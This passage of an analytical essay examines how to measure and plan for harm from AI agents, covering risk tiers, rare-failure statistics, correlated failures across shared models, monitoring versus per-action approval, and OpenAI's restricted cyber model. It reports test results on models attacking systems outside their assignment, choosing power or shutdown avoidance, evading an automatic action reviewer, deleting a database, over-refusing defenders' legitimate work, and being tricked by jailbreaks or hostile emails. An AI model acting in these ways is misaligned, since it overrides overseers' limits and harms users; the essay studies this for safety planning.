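AURA learns from its users' choices, which creates a different weakness. If a user consistently approves sign-ups, AURA can let the agent complete future low-risk ones without asking. But people who approve many requests may stop reading them carefully, so a history of approvals isn't strong evidence that the actions were safe.

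### The case for coarse tiers

Despite these problems, the AI Act's list has some advantages over a more detailed scheme. With the list, a company can find out before it builds anything whether it will probably face extra duties. A regulator can compare an agent's stated purpose with its marketing and actual use, which takes far less work than reading millions of tool calls. The category also stays the same when the developer replaces the underlying model, while a score based on the agent's behaviour might change every month. And if the regulator and the company disagree, a court can more easily decide whether software filters job applications than whether its privacy score should be 0.6 or 0.7.

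Xu and colleagues accept a similar trade-off, preferring a less accurate score because customers and insurers can see how it works. They tested their score on 5,000 traces from a coding agent. Given one failed and one successful trace, it ranked the failed one as riskier about 64% of the time, compared with 68% for a neural network trained on the sequences of tool calls.

A coarse rule can intervene more often than a selective one and still leave larger losses. On 1,000 coding traces, a rule that intervened whenever an agent deleted something, used a database or took a financial action affected 25.7% of cases, and the average loss in the worst 5% of cases was $5,018. Xu and colleagues' more selective method intervened in 18.8% of cases and reduced that average to $3,069. These losses are estimates based on their own rules, so the comparison favours their method. Even if the comparison is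 right, some companies would reasonably choose the simpler rule.

The approaches can also be combined. A coarse tier could determine which deployments need a detailed assessment, and companies could add simple rules of their own, such as limiting agents to read-only access, as several teams in Pan and colleagues' study did. But a tier that is easy to apply and enforce is only useful if it includes the right deployments. The AI Act's high-risk category would not have covered Yue's agent or the one that deleted PocketOS's database.

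### Checks against real losses

No one has shown that any of these schemes predicts the losses that agents cause. Xu and colleagues have done the most checking, comparing their categories of loss with 10,037 recorded security incidents and using 31 public cases to set the scale of the losses in dollars. Experts they asked to review the labels for 300 traces left 295 unchanged. This suggests that the labels are sensible, but it doesn't show that an agent with twice the score causes twice the damage. Even the test on 5,000 traces measured task failure rather than financial loss.

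Xu and colleagues' most impressive result is weaker evidence than it seems, because it comes from a simulation that first gave each task a probability of failure and then generated the agent's behaviour from that probability. The behaviour was therefore bound to be a good guide to the risk. In this simulation, their method had an average pricing error of $569, compared with $17,700 when every customer was charged the same premium. They acknowledge that their results aren't final insurance rates.

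The other schemes have had less testing. Satta Chiris and Mishra claim that AURA reduces unintended registrations and data leaks, but they give no figures. Narayanan and Nagaraj used a simulated inventory of 17 agents. Syed and colleagues describe their severity ratings as illustrative and say nobody has validated their wider framework. Stix and colleagues reviewed 40 scenarios of lost control from the literature, of which 12 were concrete enough to plot by severity and persistence, and none had happened. The World Economic Forum drew on workshops and interviews with practitioners, which can show whether a process is practical but not whether it prevents harm. The AI Act lets the European Commission consider past harm and reversibility when it adds uses to the high-risk list, but that doesn't test whether the existing categories predict harm from agents.

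A fair test of a method for sorting deployments by risk would need records of uneventful deployments as well as accidents, scored by people who didn't know which deployments had accidents. Insurers may eventually have suitable data, since they know how many customers they cover and how much they pay out. Xu and colleagues designed their method so that real claims could replace their assumed losses, but no record of claims exists yet for AI agents.

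## Why the number of risky uses matters for safety planning

A risk level describes a single deployment, but the harm a company or regulator has to plan for also depends on how many such deployments there are and how often the agents act. The expected-harm formula, *N* × *p* × *h*, combines these factors. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose agents take ten million email actions a day, each with a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a $50 loss. That makes about 100 losses a day, totaling $5,000. Suppose agents also take a thousand high-stakes actions a day, such as changes to banks' payment systems, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $10 million loss. That makes one loss a day on average, or $10 million.

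Only about one action in ten thousand is high-stakes, but the expected harm from these actions is 2,000 times that from all the email. Even if there were only ten of them a day, their expected harm would be $100,000 a day, 20 times that from the email.

This result depends heavily on the probability of a loss, which is usually the hardest part to measure. If the chance of a high-stakes loss were 1 in 2 million, the two kinds of action would cost the same on average. The email losses would still happen every day, while the $10 million loss would happen about once every five and a half years. An operator could easily go several years without one and learn very little about whether the risk was acceptable.

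### What a million calls can rule out

In Anthropic's sample of 998,481 tool calls, about 8,000 (0.8%) appeared irreversible. At that rate, every billion calls would include about 8 million irreversible ones. If one in 10,000 of those went badly wrong (a hypothetical rate), there would be about 800 serious failures per billion calls.

Some harms may never have appeared in the sample. If an event has probability *p* per call, the chance that a random sample of *n* calls contains no example of it is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This chance is 5% when *p* ≈ 3/*n*, an approximation known as the rule of three. For Anthropic's sample, 3/*n* is about 3 per million, so an event that never appeared could still happen about 3,000 times in every billion calls.

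The 3,000 are calls rather than incidents, so they could come from separate accidents at 3,000 companies or from a single intruder. The agents in the 2025 espionage campaign made thousands of requests.

The bound assumes that the sample is random, which is fairly safe to assume. It also assumes, less safely, that Claude would have recognised the event, that Anthropic would have reported it, and that future traffic will resemble the sampled traffic.

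If Claude detects only a fraction *d* of the real cases, the bound becomes 3/(*nd*). It doubles to 6 per million if Claude detects half of them, and rises to 30 per million if it detects a tenth. Claude is probably worst at detecting disguised attacks.

Anthropic's exclusion of small clusters weakens the bound much more. If, for example, it dropped every cluster with fewer than 500 calls, a harm could have occurred 499 times in the sample, or about 500 times per million calls, without appearing in the results. The minimum number of customers per cluster weakens the bound even further, because one customer could make any number of harmful calls without their cluster appearing. The published results therefore set no useful limit on harms that come from a handful of accounts.

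Future traffic may also contain inputs that were rare in the sample. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports that about 82% of a small open model's failures on one type of school mathematics problem occurred when the question contained one particular value. A model like this could look very reliable until a new customer sends it the inputs on which it fails.

Multiplying a failure rate by the number of uses gives an expected number of failures, which depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) repeats this calculation with three definitions. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, and the broadest also counts gibberish. For an email agent, the choice might be between counting every misfiled newsletter and counting only leaks of private information.

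### When a test finds no failures

Most safety tests are far smaller than Anthropic's sample, so finding no failures rules out less. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) cites an evaluation in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini never misgraded work in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, it might still do so as often as once in about 930 runs. The paper also cites the safety report for GPT-6 Astra, which records no attempts to get round an automatic reviewer of the model's actions. These results are reassuring, but they don't establish how rare the behaviours are.

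*OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports another test with no failures. OpenAI tested whether this version of Astra, which it trained for security research, would attack systems outside its assignment. The model did so in 0.07% of runs without safety instructions and in none with them. If each test had 1,400 runs, the first result would be a single failure, and the second test would have more than a one-in-three chance of finding none even if the instructions had no effect. The improvement on the previous model, which attacked such systems in 5.51% of runs, is much too large to be luck.

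Larger tests help only up to a point. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, for which ordinary sampling becomes impractical. A tester would need about 3 billion runs for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-billion event at least once.

### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get around part of this problem by measuring how close a model comes to failing. A model's answers vary from run to run, so a prompt that it refuses 999 times may get dangerous instructions on the thousandth. They call the chance that a prompt produces the unwanted behaviour the prompt's elicitation probability. They estimate it by running the prompt many times or, when looking for one specific answer, by calculating how likely the model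 is to give it.

They then take the ten prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities and convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). If the extreme values follow a common statistical pattern, the highest score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. Extending the line gives a forecast of the highest score among a much larger number of prompts.

Each tenfold increase in prompts therefore shrinks −log *p* for the worst prompt by the same factor. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the worst of 100 prompts has a 1-in-1,000,000 chance of producing the behaviour and the worst of 1,000 has a 1-in-10,000 chance. The forecast is then about 1 in 460 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 1 in 60 for the worst of 100,000. A developer who ran each of the first 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly see no failures and might wrongly conclude that the model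 was safe to release.

Jones and colleagues tested this method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across a wider range of settings, the figure was 72%, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been very large. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from all the prompts instead of the worst ones.

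The researchers also forecast how often the model would choose options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown, but only in multiple-choice questions. An agent's harmful action may depend on dozens of earlier steps, so running each case many times is much more expensive. The largest deployments they simulated had about a thousand times as many prompts as the test, and the prompts always came from the same source. They didn't test what happens when attackers adapt or people start using the model for new purposes. The forecasts are therefore better suited to predicting the effects of ordinary growth in volume than those of a new kind of attack on inbox agents.

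Jones and colleagues also suggest using the method for monitoring. A provider could track the highest elicitation probability in its real traffic and forecast how long the deployment could continue at low risk. This would reduce the problem of unrepresentative prompts, because the prompts would come from actual use.

### Many agents can fail together

Expected harm is the same whether failures are spread out or happen all at once, but the tail risk is very different. Suppose 1,000 companies use agents, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious failure on any given day, so there is one failure a day on average. If the failures are independent, there will practically never be more than ten in a day. If they all have the same cause, there will be no failures on 999 days out of 1,000, on average, and on the other day all 1,000 companies will have one.

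Agents often share causes of failure. Stein points out that a fault in a widely used model reaches every agent built on it, and that one bad update could set off failures across financial systems or critical infrastructure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring agents, puts the combined market share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at 80%. It also notes that each provider maintains several families of models that fail in different ways, which limits the damage from any one flaw.

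Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured how much of this shared behaviour averages out. They gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios and separated each model's trades into a response to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and a remainder. If the remainders have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average across *N* agents is

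(1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ²

Adding agents shrinks the first term but not the second. A single model had a variance of 0.021, of which 0.010 never averages out. Ten agents would therefore have a variance of about 0.011, and a thousand would still have 0.010. If the models were independent, a thousand agents would have a variance of only 0.00002.

The correlation was higher between more capable models. Whether the models came from different companies made no significant difference, although there were only 21 pairs to compare. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models shared substantially more of their errors, but unlike the first study, it found the same for models from the same developer. Using a different supplier for some of the agents is probably still worthwhile, but a company shouldn't treat two suppliers as two independent chances of getting something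 right.

Asking several models to check each other has the same weakness. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

Shared information can also make agents fail together. In a simulated market, Ross and colleagues found that prices became more accurate as models replaced traders who acted at random. But when every model read the same commentary falsely claiming that the asset was worth 25 to 30% less than its stated value, average pricing errors rose to between five and seven times the baseline. The simulation was small and the misinformation deliberately one-sided, so the result doesn't predict how a real market would behave. It suggests, though, that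 one well-written hostile email sent to thousands of inbox agents could cause thousands of failures on the same day.

A shared model also has an advantage, since its provider can fix a flaw for every customer at once. That helps if somebody notices the flaw before it does much damage.

### Whether low volume buys time

Some people take the small number of risky uses as a reason to build monitoring before writing detailed rules. As long as there are few such uses, most mistakes affect few people, and each mistake helps developers work out what to monitor. Anthropic leans toward this view. It says agent adoption is in its early days, wants investment in monitoring, and avoids strong prescriptions because the measurement of agents has only just begun.

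Others object that a misuse can do severe harm without being common. In the 2026 cases, one criminal group took data belonging to about 200 organisations through a single supplier. Anthropic cites Mitchell and colleagues, who argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents because risk grows with autonomy.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), US Federal Reserve System staff writing in a personal capacity, make a mathematical version of this objection in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They conclude that detection and reversal "cannot work" against irreversible harm, so only prevention helps. However, they assume that review can't intercept the irreversible action, which already contains most of the conclusion, and their numbers are illustrative. The argument applies to a database deletion that takes nine seconds, but much less to an intrusion that lasts for days, which a provider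 could notice and stop.

The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether small failures usually come before serious ones. If they do, a few years with few risky uses are a good opportunity to learn. But if the first serious failure could be a disaster, those years are useful only if developers also restrict the most dangerous actions now.

Safety planning also depends on how long the number of risky uses will stay low. Stein found that monthly downloads of agent tools grew 175-fold in 13 months, doubling about every seven and a half weeks. If risky actions grew at the same rate, a regulator that took a year to set up a monitoring system would face over a hundred times as many by the time it was ready. Downloads are a poor measure of use and such growth can't last, but planners shouldn't assume they have several years to prepare.

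### Anthropic's case against approving every action

Anthropic recommended that developers monitor agents after release and find ways to link separate requests into whole sessions without invading customers' privacy. It also recommended training models to recognise their own uncertainty and alert people to problems, and giving users a reliable view of what an agent is doing and a simple way to redirect it.

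Anthropic's advice to policymakers is mainly against requiring people to approve every action, which it thinks would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". It would rather policymakers asked whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. Its main evidence is that experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer individual actions but interrupt more often. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

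The case against asking people to approve every action is strong, because people who click "approve" all day stop reading. The evidence that watching and interrupting works as well is weaker. Anthropic's staff got more done with fewer interventions, but that measures usefulness rather than safety, and Claude judged whether the tasks had succeeded. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude Code's default settings push new users towards approving each action, so as users gain experience, some of the change in how they supervise it may come from changing those settings.

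Software is also unusually easy to supervise, because people can test code before releasing it. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take as much expertise as doing it. Anthropic found that people interrupt Claude Code most often to supply missing information or corrections (32% of interruptions) or because it is slow or doing too much (17%). These findings don't show that people would catch a single irreversible action in time.

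Agents' own pauses cannot yet fill this gap either. When Claude Code stopped on its own, it usually did so to offer a choice of approaches or collect information. Only 11% of these stops were to get approval before acting.

Requiring human approval only for actions that appear irreversible would avoid much of the friction of approving every action. Anthropic's argument against approving every action does not apply to this narrower rule. If each approval takes 30 seconds, approving a million actions takes about 8,300 hours, while approving only the 0.8% that appear irreversible takes about 67 hours. The agent's software would have to identify those actions before they ran, and it would sometimes be wrong. People would also need to read each request properly, which is more likely when there are fewer requests.

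### Restricting a capability before anyone uses it

OpenAI planned for Astra's cyber abilities without waiting for evidence of how many people would misuse them. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal. In August 2026, when Astra had no customers and therefore no risky use outside the company, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level.

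OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model had crossed the threshold, and the company limited its advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. According to Fortune (2026), the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI planned to widen access through Daybreak, its two-tier programme for approved defenders. OpenAI describes Daybreak Blue as the starting point for most defensive work, while Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically for security research and testing.

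Riley reports that by 5 November OpenAI was extending early access to Astra through Daybreak Blue to more organisations and to individual researchers. It had also released GPT-6 Cyber to selected Daybreak Red customers, whose requests must come from approved networks by default. Google and Anthropic also restrict access to their models' cyber abilities.

This approach suits harms too severe to learn from by experience, but it can also hinder legitimate users. Before Astra's release, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates from the leading models. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work too, including work unrelated to security.

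Applying a capability threshold also requires judgment. Riley reports that neither Astra nor GPT-6 Cyber got past fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own set of challenges, although OpenAI rates both as Critical. The rating may be appropriately cautious, since both models found previously unknown flaws in real software, but another company could have seen the same results and waited to assign it.

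The number of risky uses still matters when access is restricted. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for the previous model. At that rate, it would fail to refuse about 85 of a thousand attempts and 85,000 of a million, though those attempts would still have to get past other safeguards. A cyber threshold also doesn't address the many small mistakes that agents make with email, for which volume is the better guide.

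In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose extending restricted access beyond cyber abilities. They assign a tier to a system's capability, autonomy, domain and intended use, and the highest tier determines who may use the system, so a low score on one factor can't offset a high score on another. They also point out that once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can monitor its use or withdraw access. A provider's restrictions on its own model help only until an unrestricted model becomes equally capable.

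### What a planner should track

Planning by volume and planning by capability need different measurements. The triggers in this table are untested suggestions based on the preceding calculations and cases.

| Quantity | Change that should trigger action | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Number of high-stakes actions | Doubles since the last estimate of the failure rate | Repeat the estimate with a larger sample |
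| Chance that an action causes harm | Upper end of the plausible range implies more expected harm than the planner has agreed to accept | Reduce permissions or add safeguards |
| Largest loss from one action | Exceeds what the people affected could recover from | Remove the permission or require prior approval, whatever the volume |
| Irreversible actions without prior approval | Number or share keeps rising | Find the deployments responsible and add an approval step |
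| Dependence on one model | An essential service and its backup use the same model | Arrange a backup that works without it, and introduce updates gradually |
| Share of harmful actions that monitoring detects | Falls in tests with planted examples | Raise the estimates of harm that rely on it, and repair the monitoring |
| Dangerous capabilities | Testers can no longer rule out a critical level | Restrict access before release |

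The number of high-stakes actions matters even if their share of all actions stays the same. By the rule of three, 3,000 test runs without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000, or no more than one expected failure in 1,000 actions. If the number of actions doubles to 2,000, keeping expected failures to one takes 6,000 test runs without a failure, even though the agent hasn't changed.

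No single organisation can measure all of these quantities. A provider can count actions and plant test cases in its monitoring, but its customers know much more about how much harm a mistake would do. A regulator may be the only body that can find out whether several banks depend on the same model. Providers could help by publishing roughly how many irreversible actions their agents take each month, and what share of all actions these make up.
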